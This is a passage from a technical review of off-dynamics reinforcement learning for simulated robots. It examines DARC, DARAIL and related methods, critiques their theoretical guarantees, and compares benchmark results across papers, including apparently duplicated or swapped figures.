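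This happens because the two sets of samples hardly overlap. A classifier can then separate them perfectly, and making its boundary steeper keeps improving the fit, so the data no longer determine how large the ratio should be. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows noticeably inaccurate estimates even for two round clouds of points centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), whose divergence is only 9 nats.

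Adding noise to the classifiers' inputs makes the samples overlap but weakens the correction. Guo and colleagues chose the noise scale from 0.1, 0.2 and 1. In the one-joint model with an exact simulator, these scales would give penalties of 50, 12.5 and 0.5 points for a full push. The classifiers estimate the ratio badly at the smallest scale, while the penalty at the largest is too small to matter much.

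This account does not easily explain why DARC did learn to send the dead joint a command near zero when the damage was in the target, since the exact penalty is the same in both directions. A possible reason is that the same error does more harm when the source is broken. Suppose an imperfect correction leaves small random commands to the joint. If the source motor is dead, these commands have no effect during practice, and the robot has to cope with the disturbances for the first time in the target. When the damage is in the target instead, the robot practises with the disturbances and later runs without them.

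The inference does not apply to the gravity tests, where even an exact correction would do little to guide the policy. Missing support could explain the drop from 4,897 to 653 even if the classifiers made no errors.

### Copying the movement instead of the commands

DARAIL starts from the observation that DARC's runs in the source look like good behaviour for the target, even when its policy fails there. It trains a second policy to produce the same sequence of states under the target's dynamics:

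1. DARC trains a policy in the source, and the method records 20 of its runs there as demonstrations.
2. A new policy acts in the source and takes one target step for every hundred source steps. It records no rewards in the target.
3. Two classifiers, trained as in DARC, estimate the importance weight w for each source transition.
4. Another network, the discriminator, receives pairs of successive states. It learns to tell the new policy's pairs from those in the demonstrations. The method weights the new policy's source pairs by w, so that they stand in for pairs from the target.
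5. Soft actor-critic trains the new policy on the source transitions, with a reward that combines the discriminator's output and the true reward.

The discriminator receives no actions, so the new policy learns to match DARC's states but can use different actions to reach them. If it copied DARC's actions too, it would reproduce DARC's policy and fail in the target in the same way. On the cheetah, for example, the new policy can keep DARC's stride and drop the arbitrary thigh action that disrupts it in the target.

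DARAIL's reward is R = R̂ + w(r − R̂), where r is the true reward and R̂ is an imitation score equal to −log D. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the new policy. If a transition is equally likely in both domains, w is 1 and R equals r. If it is impossible in the target, w is 0 and R equals R̂. Guo and colleagues took the idea from doubly robust estimation, which corrects a rough estimate using weighted real outcomes. The correction in DARAIL is incomplete, because the average of R over source outcomes equals the average target reward only if R̂ has the same average in both domains.

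Although DARAIL aims to imitate in the target, it trains the new policy on source transitions. It therefore cannot teach the cheetah to use a thigh motor that never works in the source. Its error bound replaces the return assumption with a limit on the importance weights, but the method still needs a source robot that can demonstrate behavior worth copying.

### What DARAIL gained

The next table compares returns in the target. "Imitation only" is a version of DARAIL without the true reward.

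| Test | Robot | DARC | Imitation only | DARAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken source | Cheetah | 4,133 | 6,402 | 7,067 |
| Broken source | Ant | 4,280 | 3,239 | 5,357 |
| Broken source | Walker | 2,669 | 2,330 | 4,366 |
| Broken source | Reacher | −26.3 | −13.9 | −13.7 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Cheetah | 653 | 2,666 | 4,093 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Ant | 1,587 | 990 | 3,472 |
| Gravity × 1.5 | Walker | 257 | 525 | 4,409 |
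| Gravity × 1.5 | Reacher | −55.3 | −16.5 | −9.5 |

DARAIL beat DARC in all eight cases. Imitation alone was worse than DARC in three, so much of the gain comes from adding the true reward. The choice of demonstrations also matters, since results were much worse when Guo and colleagues used runs of the best source policy instead of DARC's runs.

On the broken cheetah, DARAIL scored 7,067, almost the same as DARC's 6,995 in the source and well below 8,543. One would expect this from a method that closes the gap between the domains without giving the robot a new ability. DARC should have scored about the same with its thigh command set to zero. On the reacher, zeroing the dead motor's command should have given −11.2, slightly better than DARAIL. This change requires knowing which motor was dead in the source, but someone who built or damaged the source robot usually knows that.

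The gains under stronger gravity are more impressive, because no single command can remove that mismatch. On the ant and the reacher, DARAIL exceeded the return DARC had reached in the source, which copying alone is unlikely to do.

DARAIL uses more target data than DARC because it trains DARC first. With 50,000 target steps for each method, DARAIL kept its full lead on the broken-source cheetah and walker. On the ant, its lead shrank from 1,077 points to 410, with a standard deviation of 872 for DARAIL.

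### Failures and odd figures

On the ant at half gravity, DARAIL scored only 990 against DARC's 2,058. DARC's runs in the source had earned only 348, so the second policy had poor demonstrations to copy. The six other methods all scored between 970 and 984, about what an ant earns by standing still for a whole episode. DARAIL also scored lower than DARC, 5,193 against 5,961, on an ant in a medium one and a half times as dense. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a very large shift or too little data can leave the method without good demonstrations.

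Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile:

- In the denser medium, the cheetah's "optimal" return is 6,309, but DARC earned 8,833 and DARAIL 11,515. On the ant, the "optimal" figure is 3,288, also far below both methods. These figures cannot be upper limits and presumably come from policies that had not finished learning.
- At half gravity, DARAIL's score on the cheetah is 5,485 in one table and 4,093 in another. The lower figure and its standard deviation are identical to those at one and a half times gravity, so it may be a copying error. Importance-weighted soft actor-critic scored 4,896, so the choice of figure decides which method won.
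- The ant's averages for DARC in both domains and for DARAIL are the same at one and a half times gravity as at half density. Only the standard deviations differ.

The broken-source results contain no such duplicates, so they are the safer evidence. But DARAIL still scores 4,366 on the walker, above the published optimum of 3,899. If the true optimum for the cheetah is also higher than published, missing ability accounts for more of DARC's shortfall than the one-third calculated above.

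### Getting the missing movement from the target

Daoudi and colleagues use imitation in the opposite direction. Their method, FOOD, trains the policy in the source and penalises it for transitions unlike those recorded in the target, which serve as the demonstrations. FOOD improved on earlier methods in most of their tests. The penalty steers the policy away from movements that are impossible in the target, but the source robot must still be able to reproduce the recordings, so a dead motor in the source robot would still be an obstacle.

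If the source robot cannot make a movement, information about that movement has to come from target data. Tests of DVDF and DROCO also used sources with restricted joints, but those policies learned partly from recordings of an intact target, which show the joints moving freely. Guo and colleagues' later method, *MOBODY*, similarly draws on target data for its target model.

Source data can still help when none of the transitions fit the target. *Generative Support Realignment for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cheetah whose body differs so much between the domains that the method excludes every source transition. The method still keeps the source states and generates what the target cheetah would do from those close to postures in the target data. This worked much better than training on target data alone, reusing the source data directly or selecting the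 most similar source transitions. A posture can be useful even if the recorded next step is wrong for the target, as long as the target data are good enough to predict the right one.

### Separating missing support from estimation error

Researchers who control both simulators can calculate Δr exactly, so they could test whether the classifiers caused DARC's gap. They would add the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the next state in each simulator. For every source transition, they would set both simulators to the same state, apply the same command and record the noise-free results, m_source and m_target. The exact correction is then

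Δr = (‖s' − m_source‖² − ‖s' − m_target‖²) / (2σ²)

They would train one DARC policy with this exact formula and another with the usual classifiers, both on the cheetah with a dead source motor. If estimation error caused the gap, the exact version should learn to leave the thigh idle and earn about the same reward in both domains. The amount by which it still fell short of a well-trained target policy would measure what a policy cannot learn on the damaged source. If the exact version still sent the thigh arbitrary commands, the classifiers would not be the cause, and the learning algorithm or its entropy bonus would be more likely.

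Nobody can calculate the exact ratio on a real robot. The closest substitute would be an estimator designed for distributions that barely overlap, such as the one in *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), which connects the two distributions through noisy intermediate ones.

The same comparison at 1.5 times normal gravity, where even the exact correction should leave a large gap, would serve as a control.

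## What the theorems guarantee

Several of the methods above come with theorems that, if their assumptions hold, can show how a method will do on new robots and faults, which experiments on a few simulated robots cannot show. Most of these theorems give an upper bound on how much return a policy can lose because of the dynamics shift. When rewards are never negative, no policy can lose more than the highest possible return, so a bound above that level holds for every policy and is uninformative.

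### The general bound

Xu and colleagues prove a bound for any policy π when rewards lie between 0 and r_max:

J_target(π) ≥ J_source(π) − [2γr_max/(1−γ)²] × D

J is the discounted return. D is the total variation between the source and target dynamics, averaged over the steps the policy takes in the source, with early steps weighted more heavily.

The proof changes the dynamics one step at a time. Imagine a run that follows the source dynamics for its first j steps and the target dynamics after that. With j = 0 it is an ordinary target run, and as j grows it turns into a source run. Raising j by one changes the outcome of a single step, so the return changes by the discounted difference in value between the two possible next states. Adding up these changes gives an exact equation:

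J_source(π) − J_target(π) = [γ/(1−γ)] × E[V(s'_source) − V(s'_target)]

V is the policy's value function in the target, and E averages over the policy's steps in the source. No value exceeds r_max/(1−γ), so the average difference in value at a step is at most twice that maximum times the total variation. This gives the bound.

At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 r_max and the bound subtracts 19,800 r_max × D, so it guarantees nothing once D exceeds 1/198, or about 0.5%. The factor of two can be dropped because values are never negative, but that only raises the threshold to about 1%.

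The bound is strict because small differences can reduce the return by that much. Suppose a robot earns one point per step and never falls in the source. In the target, it has a small chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall. D then equals that per-step chance. The table gives losses as a share of the source return.

| Chance of a fall per step | Actual loss | Loss the bound allows |
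|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 198% |

For small shifts, the bound is only about twice the true loss, so a much better guarantee requires another assumption about the robot, such as that it can recover from a stumble.

A dead joint puts D far outside the range where the bound is useful. In a simulator without randomness, total variation is 1 whenever the policy sends the joint a command that would have moved it. D is then the share of steps with such a command, so the bound becomes vacuous once the policy uses the joint on one step in 198. If the policy uses the joint at every step, the bound allows a loss of 198 times the highest possible return.

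Pinsker's inequality turns this bound into one that uses K, the average KL divergence from source to target:

J_target(π) ≥ J_source(π) − [γr_max/(1−γ)²] × √(2K)

This version of the bound guarantees nothing once K exceeds about 0.00005. In the one-joint model of DARC's penalty, with noise σ = 0.5, a full push has a KL divergence of 2. Commands to the dead joint would have to stay below about half a percent of full strength for the bound to be informative.

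### Comparing values

VGDF, the filter that compares the values of next states, has a bound that stays closer to the exact equation:

J_target(π) ≥ J_source(π) − [γ/(1−γ)] × E|E_source[V(s')] − E_target[V(s')]|

This bound differs from the equation only by the absolute value, which prevents a gain in one situation from cancelling a loss in another. It is never looser than the total-variation bound, which results from replacing each value difference with its maximum. In the falling-robot example, it equals the true loss because the shift never helps.

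The value bound improves most on the total variation bound when the two domains lead to different states of similar value. In the earlier grid example, the two domains lead to squares worth about 0.82 and 0.80. If only the first move differs, the value bound allows a loss of 0.016 points, while the total variation bound allows a loss of 198 points, even though a policy can earn at most 1 point in this task.

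The learner does not know V, the policy's value in the target. VGDF estimates it from limited target data, and the theorem does not cover errors in that estimate or the filter itself. The filter keeps the best quarter of each source batch however large the value differences are, so a batch with no suitable transitions still contributes a quarter of its data. The theorem is a good reason to compare values, but it does not guarantee that a policy trained on the selected transitions will do well.

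For recorded source data, Xu and colleagues prove another version of the bound, with an extra loss of up to 4r_max/(1−γ)² times the average total variation between the learned policy and the policy that made the recordings. At γ = 0.99, this term alone makes the bound uninformative when the two policies differ by 0.25%. By comparison, two policies differ by 4% if they draw a torque from normal distributions with the same spread and means a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The term supports VGDF's decision to imitate recorded actions when the source is offline, but no useful policy would stay close enough to the recordings for the bound to be informative.

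### DARC's theorem

The theorem of Eysenbach and colleagues compares the policy that DARC learns with the best target policy π*, where J now includes the entropy bonus and has no discount:

J_target(π_DARC) ≥ J_target(π*) − 4R_max√(ε/2)

R_max is again the largest return of any trajectory, and ε limits the total KL divergence from source to target over an episode. With ε = 0.005, the theorem allows the policy to lose up to 20% of R_max. At ε = 0.125 the allowed loss reaches R_max, so the theorem guarantees nothing for tasks with returns between 0 and R_max. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the guarantee disappears at ε = 0.5 instead.

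Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the allowance averages 0.000125 per step. In the one-joint model with σ = 0.5, a single full push uses 16 times the allowance for the whole episode.

The proof has three steps:

1. Maximising the corrected reward is equivalent to maximising the ordinary reward among policies whose total KL divergence is at most ε, for some value of ε.
2. For any policy in that set, the returns in the two domains differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, applied to whole trajectories.
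3. If π* is in the set, π_DARC earns at least as much as π* in the source. Moving both policies to the target can lower the return of π_DARC by 2R_max√(ε/2) and raise that of π* by the same amount, which gives the factor of 4.

The third step requires π* to be in the set, but Eysenbach and colleagues assume only that π* earns similar returns in both domains. They write that this assumption guarantees membership, but their second step proves the converse, that policies in the set have similar returns. A policy can earn the same return in both domains while moving quite differently in each.

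The theorem can fail as stated. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, after which the episode ends. Action A earns 4 points and action B earns none. B has the same result in both domains. A leaves the robot with its left foot forward in the source and its right foot forward in the target, with a one in 485 million chance of the opposite result. The position of the feet does not affect the reward, so π* earns exactly the same in both domains and the assumption holds.

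But the KL divergence of A is 20, so its average corrected reward is 4 − 20 = −16. DARC therefore chooses A about once in nine million attempts and earns almost nothing. DARC's total mismatch is only about 0.000002. With R_max = 20, the theorem would limit the loss to less than 0.1 points, but the actual loss is about 4. The agent that Xu and colleagues found stuck in a room had a similar problem, because the penalty for a nearly harmless mismatch outweighed the reward.

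Assuming directly that π* is in the set repairs the proof. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* states DARC's assumption in this stronger form and calls it stringent.

The assumption and the theorem also define π* differently. In the assumption, π* maximises the ordinary reward, while in the theorem it maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus. If the target has a dead thigh motor, a policy that maximises only the ordinary reward can leave that motor idle. With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy sends the motor random commands, because randomness increases the bonus and the commands have no effect. In the source, where the motor works, the same commands would shake the leg. The argument that a broken target satisfies DARC's assumption therefore applies to the policy in the assumption but not to the one in the theorem.

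### Nobody chooses ε

The first step of the proof establishes only that some ε exists. Its value is the total mismatch of the policy DARC ends up with, which depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the weight of the correction. An engineer therefore cannot lower ε directly to get a stronger guarantee.

The one-joint model shows how large that mismatch is. Suppose a dead joint offers no reward in the source, so only the penalty and the entropy bonus affect its command. With both at a weight of 1, as in the theorem, the best policy sends small random commands with a standard deviation of σ/k, where k is the joint's response to a full command. The average penalty is then

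E[(ka)²/(2σ²)] = 1/2

This holds for any σ small enough that the limits on the command have no effect. Less noise increases the penalty on a command of a given size, but the policy then issues smaller commands, and the two effects cancel.

One step therefore contributes four times the mismatch at which the theorem stops guaranteeing anything. Over 1,000 steps, ε is about 500 and the bound on the loss is 63 R_max. DARC did best in experiments in this broken-target case, but the theorem does not explain that success, since its bound counts small, harmless twitches as if they could ruin the whole run.

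### DARC and DARAIL with a broken source

The DARAIL paper also bounds DARC's loss when π* is outside the set. The bound includes the term 2R_max√(KL/2), where the KL divergence is now from target to source and covers the whole trajectory of π*. If the source motor works only 20% of the time, a single powered push adds up to ln 5, or 1.6, to the divergence, which is enough to make the term 1.8 R_max. If the source motor is always dead and the simulator is exact, the term is infinite.

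This result sets only an upper limit on the loss, and a policy may lose much less than that, so it does not demonstrate DARC's performance gap, although Guo and colleagues say it does. The evidence that DARC does poorly with a broken source comes from experiments.

DARAIL's own theorem concerns the second policy, ζ, which imitates DARC's runs from the source. In outline, it states that

J_target(π*) − J_target(ζ) ≤ B + ‖r‖ × (imitation error + sampling error)

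B is the amount by which the trained DARC policy falls short of an ideal one in the source. The factor ‖r‖ measures how hard it is to build the true reward out of functions that the discriminator can represent. The imitation error covers what ζ fails to reproduce, and the sampling error comes from having only m demonstrated pairs of states. Part of the sampling error is

(6W + 1) × Δ × √(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

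Here W is the largest importance weight, Δ is the largest absolute value of the discriminator's output, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. DARAIL records 20 demonstrations, which for the cheetah makes 20,000 pairs. With Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and W = 100, the upper end of the clipping interval, this term is 6.3. Two averages of a quantity between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so a term this large makes the bound uninformative. With W = 5, as for a motor that works 20% of the time, the term falls to 0.32. The theorem can therefore be informative about an intermittent fault, although the formula requires independent pairs and successive pairs from one run are not independent.

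When a source motor is permanently dead, W has no upper limit. Clipping the weights at 100 does not restore the theorem's guarantee, because clipped weights no longer convert source averages into target averages.

The proof also sets to zero, without bounding it, the difference between the return of π* in the target and the return, entropy bonus included, of an ideal DARC policy in the source. Guo and colleagues justify this by saying that ideal DARC reproduces the target's optimal trajectories in the source. A source cheetah with a dead thigh motor cannot reproduce them if the best gait uses the thigh. Going by the returns they published, the omitted term was roughly 1,550 points on that robot. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about what the source robot can do, although Guo and colleagues suggest that the theorem needs none.

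Two further steps look doubtful. The proof treats source pairs with single-step weights as equivalent to target pairs, but these weights correct only the next state, not how often each state occurs. The proof also bounds the reward summed over an episode by a distance between single pairs of states. That seems to require an extra factor for the episode's length, which would be 1,000 for the cheetah.

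### Two bounds from 2026

The theorem behind DADiff replaces the KL divergence between next states with a sum of divergences over the stages of a diffusion model's denoising process. Chen and colleagues start both domains from the same noise, which removes one term, and note that the earlier method PAR corresponds to a single stage. For any one state and action, this sum is at least as large as the divergence between next states, so splitting the divergence into stages alone does not tighten the guarantee. The bound can still be tighter than the KL bound above when the mismatch is concentrated in a few situations, because it averages the square roots of the divergences instead of taking the square root of their average. The stages are useful in practice because a diffusion model can estimate the divergence at each one.

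LoDADA, the filter that estimates mismatch by region, comes with a guarantee for fixed datasets. In *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the possible loss has three parts:

C + [4R_max/(1−γ)] × √(1 − e^(−κ)) + [2R_max/(1−γ)] × TV

κ is a limit on the KL divergence between the dynamics. The square root stays below 1 however large κ becomes, unlike the √(ε/2) in DARC's theorem. But if R_max is the largest reward per step, the middle part alone reaches the highest possible return at κ = 0.065. TV is the average total variation between the policy learned from filtered source data and a policy learned from target data alone.

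C bounds the loss of that target-only policy. The other two parts can only add to it, so the guarantee with source data is never better than the guarantee without them. A theorem of this form can limit the harm from using source data, but it cannot show that using them helps.

### Whether source data reduce the need for target data

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, address the benefit directly. Their learner has recorded source data and can act in the target, but does not know where the dynamics differ. There are S states, A actions and H steps in an episode. They prove that for every algorithm there is a pair of domains in which a number of target samples proportional to

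H³SA/x²

still leaves an expected loss of at least x. The best algorithms that learn only in the target need about the same number, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case, then, source data reduce the need for target data by no more than a constant factor. Halving the acceptable loss takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the episode takes eight times as many.

The result holds even when the domains are very similar. It requires only that the total variation can reach 48x/H², which is about 0.01% for H = 100 and x = 0.02. This is consistent with the general bound, which guarantees a small loss when the shift is small. A policy from a similar source may already be good, and the lower bound concerns removing the small loss that remains.

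That last part takes many trials because small differences are hard to detect. If one command leads to a clean stride 50% of the time and another 51%, telling them apart takes on the order of 10,000 trials. Source data cannot show which is better if a shift of one percentage point could have reversed their order.

Qu and colleagues also prove a positive result for β-separable shifts, in which the dynamics for each state and action are either identical in the two domains or differ by a total variation of at least β. A learner that knows β has to test each action only closely enough to rule out a change of that size, and it can rely on the source data where it finds no change. Their algorithm, HySRL, never needs more target samples than the best target-only methods, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and in many cases it needs fewer. In a grid world, it also learned from fewer samples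 than a leading target-only method.

A dead motor in a noise-free simulator fits this definition. Commands that leave the motor idle have the same results as before, and the results of all other commands differ by a total variation of 1, so β = 1. Altered gravity may also have β = 1, but it changes almost every transition, which leaves little to reuse. If the simulator is noisy, the difference shrinks toward zero as commands to the dead motor get weaker, so no positive β covers every command.

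The numbers are hard to apply to a robot because these theorems treat each state as separate. Dividing each of the 17 numbers that describe the cheetah's state into ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ states, far too many to test one by one. Neural networks can learn from less data because they generalise between similar states, which the theorems don't account for.

### Learning for the worst case without target data

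Other theorems give the number of source episodes that worst-case training needs when the target can be anything within total variation distance ρ of the source. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced what it describes as the first provably efficient algorithm of this kind that does not treat every state separately. The algorithm assumes that rewards and dynamics are linear in d known features of the state and action.

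Liu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, improved on it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's average loss over K episodes is at most

dH × min(1/ρ, H)/√K

They also proved that, in general, no algorithm can do better than d√H × min(1/ρ, H)/√K. With d = 10, H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 100 million episodes to bring the average loss down to one point, while the lower bound is about one million. The 2024 predecessor would need about 10,000 times as many episodes as the newer algorithm.

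More uncertainty can make learning easier. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the loss limit tenfold and the required episodes a hundredfold. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case dynamics can end a run with 10% probability at each step, so rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead hardly count. This leaves less to learn, but the resulting policy also does little to secure long-term rewards.

These results measure loss against the best worst-case return, not the best return in the actual target. In the earlier example with normal and double gravity, short steps are optimal for the worst case, so their loss is zero. They still earn 1,500 points less than long leaps if gravity is normal.

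Missing support is a problem here too. Liu, Wang and Xu show that if the target can reach states that never occur in the source, the average loss can stay proportional to ρH however many episodes the learner runs. They avoid this by assuming a fail state that earns nothing and that the robot cannot leave. The worst dynamics then move probability from the best outcomes to the fail state, whose value the learner knows is zero without having visited it. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10 and 6 with equal probability, for an ordinary average of 8. With ρ = 0.1, the worst dynamics move 0.1 of probability from the better state to the fail state, and the average falls to 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.

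The walker and the hopper nearly meet this assumption because their episodes end with a fall, but the cheetah does not. A dead motor also does not always lead to a fail state. It may leave the robot in an awkward posture that the robot could recover from, and treating such postures as total failures would make the policy more cautious than necessary.

### Errors in networks and falls during training

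DARC's theorem assumes that the correction Δr is exact and that the policy maximises the corrected reward perfectly. If the classifiers are off by 0.01 at each step, always in the same direction, the error adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps. That is 80 times the total mismatch at which the theorem no longer guarantees anything. DARAIL's bound includes terms for imperfect training but assumes the importance weights are exact. None of these theorems predicts how accurate a neural network will be after training on 5,000 target transitions.

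The theorems also don't cover what happens to the robot while it learns. DARC has to run partly trained policies in the target, but its guarantee applies only to the final policy. Qu and colleagues count target samples, but they count one in which the robot breaks a leg the same as any other. Liu, Wang and Xu recommend changing the policy rarely where switching is risky, and their algorithm does so, but it learns in the source.

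A guarantee about average return does not guarantee safety, even for the final policy. A policy that earns 5,000 in each of 99 runs, then destroys the robot and earns nothing in the hundredth, still averages 4,950. A safety guarantee would have to bound the probability of destructive events directly, both during adaptation and afterwards.

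## Do specialised methods beat simply mixing the data?

The theorems guarantee little, so the choice between methods depends on experiments. The obvious baseline is simple mixing, which trains an ordinary algorithm on source and target transitions together and ignores the difference in physics. It needs no classifiers, filters or target model, so a specialised method's added complexity is justified only if it performs better with the same target data.

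### Six methods on one benchmark

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues compared six methods on their benchmark, ODRL. They ran each method with five random seeds, using a million source steps and 100,000 target steps. Sixteen tasks used the ant and the walker, with altered gravity, friction, joint ranges or body shapes. Four used mazes, and four used a robot hand that had to twirl a pen or open a door.

The six methods were DARC, VGDF, PAR and three versions of soft actor-critic. One version mixed the data, one applied importance weights to the source data, and one trained in the source and was then fine-tuned in the target.

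| Method | Data that train the policy | Walking robots | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Both, with source rewards penalised | Best overall | Failed |
| VGDF | Both, with source data filtered | About as good as PAR | Failed |
| DARC | Source, with corrected rewards | Varied by task | Comparatively good |
| Importance weights | Source, weighted | Often worse than DARC | Comparatively good |
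| Simple mixing | Both, unchanged | Good on many tasks | Weak |
| Fine-tuning | Source first, then target | Often poor with altered gravity or bodies | Weak |

The benchmark paper shows these results as charts, so the table gives rankings instead of scores. No method was best in every setting, and none achieved a meaningful return in the mazes. DARC did well on the hand but poorly on an ant with all its legs at half size.

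Lyu and colleagues think VGDF failed on the hand because such a complex body is hard to model. PAR often overestimated the value of actions there, and they attribute this to poor reward penalties. The two methods that worked best on the hand both use classifiers, which fits Eysenbach and colleagues' argument that classifying a transition is easier than predicting it.

The strong results for simple mixing surprised the researchers, but the comparison with DARC does not isolate the effect of reward correction. DARC uses target transitions only to train its classifiers, whereas mixing trains the policy directly on them. This difference could explain why mixing performs better, even if reward correction is useful.

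### Why mixing can work

In ODRL, simple mixing draws half of each training batch from the source domain and half from the target domain. Since there are ten times as many source transitions, the algorithm uses each target transition about ten times as often as each source transition.

The mix of source and target data in each batch can change which action the policy picks. Suppose a hard push is worth 10 in the source and 2 in the target, while a gentle push is worth 7 and 6. If each push is as common in one dataset as in the other, batches with equal shares of source and target data give the hard push an average value of 6 and the gentle push 6.5. The policy then picks the gentle push, which is right for the target. If the batches kept the data's ratio of ten source samples to one target sample, the values would be 9.3 and 6.9, and the policy would pick the hard push.

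Mixing the data should also do less harm when the two domains behave the same way on most steps, which can happen when a joint's range is restricted. This may be why VGDF without its filter did well with broken joints but failed with altered bodies.

### Better ordinary algorithms

RLPD was one of the strongest methods in ODRL's tests with recorded source data and an online target. It is an ordinary algorithm for combining recorded data with new experience, and it does not account for the difference in physics. It trains ten value networks and normalises their internal signals, which helps prevent overestimated values.

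RLPD did better than the specialised methods on many walking tasks and was the only method that consistently did well on the hand. Lyu and colleagues suggest building future methods for the hand on RLPD instead of soft actor-critic. A specialised method built on a weak algorithm may do better than that algorithm trained on mixed data, but still do worse than a better algorithm trained on mixed data.

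Recordings from better policies did not reliably help either. On many tasks, source data from an expert policy led to worse results than source data from a medium policy or from that policy's training history. Expert recordings may cover too few situations for a damaged robot to learn how to recover. Target recordings from a random policy were rarely enough to learn from, and even those from an expert policy sometimes gave poor results.

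### Misleading signs of difficulty and success

A harsher restriction does not always make transfer harder, as ODRL's results for the ant's ankles showed. *MOBODY*'s scores for an ordinary algorithm trained on mixed data follow the same pattern. The algorithm scored 37 on the door task when the finger joints kept a quarter of their range, but 56 when they kept an eighth. On the cheetah, it scored 2 with the torso at half size, but 28 with the torso at a fifth.

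The scoring may explain part of this, since damage can also lower the expert return used to calculate each score. The policy that produced the target recordings may also have learned a usable gait more easily on one body than another.

Return in the source was an equally poor guide to performance in the target. On the ant with half the normal friction, VGDF did well in the target but poorly in the source, while DARC and importance weighting generally did well in the source but poorly in the target. An engineer therefore cannot choose a method or its settings by how well the policy performs in the simulator.

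### The same baselines in different papers

Many papers since 2024 have claimed better results than ODRL's methods. To check whether their comparisons agree, one can look at baselines that several papers share:

- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an ordinary offline algorithm that learns only from recorded actions. Here it trains on mixed data.
- DARA, the offline version of DARC, corrects the source rewards.
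- BOSA, from 2024, ignores transitions that a learned target model considers unlikely and keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

*MOBODY* and *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced LoDADA, both report scores for the cheetah with altered gravity, using medium-quality recordings. *MOBODY* averages over three seeds, whereas the LoDADA paper averages over five. Each cell below gives the mean and standard deviation.

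| Gravity | Paper | IQL | DARA | BOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | *MOBODY* | 9.6 ± 4.3 | 12.9 ± 1.0 | 9.3 ± 1.9 |
| × 0.1 | LoDADA paper | 12.9 ± 1.0 | 9.6 ± 4.3 | 9.3 ± 1.9 |
| × 0.5 | *MOBODY* | 44.2 ± 2.9 | 46.1 ± 1.9 | 44.0 ± 5.7 |
| × 0.5 | LoDADA paper | 43.7 ± 3.0 | 40.9 ± 5.5 | 39.9 ± 5.6 |
| × 2 | *MOBODY* | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 31.9 ± 1.3 | 27.9 ± 0.9 |
| × 2 | LoDADA paper | 31.1 ± 0.3 | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 28.5 ± 1.2 |
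| × 5 | *MOBODY* | 44.0 ± 23.1 | 27.7 ± 17.0 | 18.0 ± 12.0 |
| × 5 | LoDADA paper | 20.9 ± 21.5 | 32.4 ± 18.5 | 11.3 ± 1.8 |

The papers rank IQL and DARA in opposite orders at every gravity level. At a tenth of normal gravity, the two methods' scores and standard deviations are exactly swapped between the papers. At a tenth of normal friction, one score also appears under IQL in one paper and under DARA in the other. One paper has probably swapped the labels, which would explain why the order reverses in all four cases.

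BOSA's scores at a tenth of normal gravity are identical in the two papers, despite the different numbers of seeds. The papers share two authors, who may have reused some results. Their agreement on BOSA therefore cannot count as a replication.

### Broken joints in both directions

The papers test transfer with restricted joints in opposite directions. *MOBODY* transfers from an intact robot to one with restricted joints, using 5,000 target transitions. In their DROCO tests, Qiao and colleagues restrict the source robot's joints and use more target data. Scores from the two settings are not comparable, but each paper shows how much a method gains over mixing the data. The averages below come from the published scores for individual tasks.

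| Tests | Tasks | IQL on mixed data | DARA | BOSA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MOBODY*, gravity and friction | 32 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 44.6 |
| *MOBODY*, restricted target joints | 16 | 44.5 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 55.3 |
| *MOBODY*, altered target body | 16 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 39.4 |
| *MOBODY*, robot hand | 8 | 37.6 | 31.5 | 23.1 | 41.6 |
| Qiao and colleagues, restricted source joints | 16 | 57.8 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 69.1 |

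On average, DARA did no better than mixing in either direction, and BOSA did worse. However, the results varied widely between tasks. With expert data and restricted source joints, BOSA scored 35 points higher than mixing on the cheetah but 48 points lower on the walker.

DARA's result may be due more to the weight of its correction than to the idea behind it. The ODRL version, which *MOBODY* uses, limits the correction to between −10 and 10 and then multiplies it by 0.1, so the correction can change the reward by at most one point per step. A cheetah running well earns about five points per step. The correction did help the hopper in DARA's own tests, which used a different offline algorithm.

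*MOBODY* appears to contain a copying error. It reports the same BOSA scores and standard deviations for the cheetah with restricted thighs as for the hopper with a restricted foot, at both levels. DARA's figures also match at the medium level. Without the two cheetah tasks, DARA averages 47.1 on restricted joints and IQL 45.6, which reverses their order.

The newest methods have a clearer advantage over mixing. MOBODY beat mixed IQL on 12 of the 16 tasks with restricted target joints, and its average lead was 11 points. Its largest gain was on the walker with severely restricted feet, where it scored 58 and IQL scored 7. DROCO also led mixed IQL by 11 points on average.

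The earlier filters IGDF and OTDF gained much less in the DROCO tests, averaging about 60, two or three points above mixing. OTDF scored below mixing on 10 of the 16 tasks, but its average was higher because of large gains on a few others, mostly with expert data.

### How seeds and tuning affect the ranking

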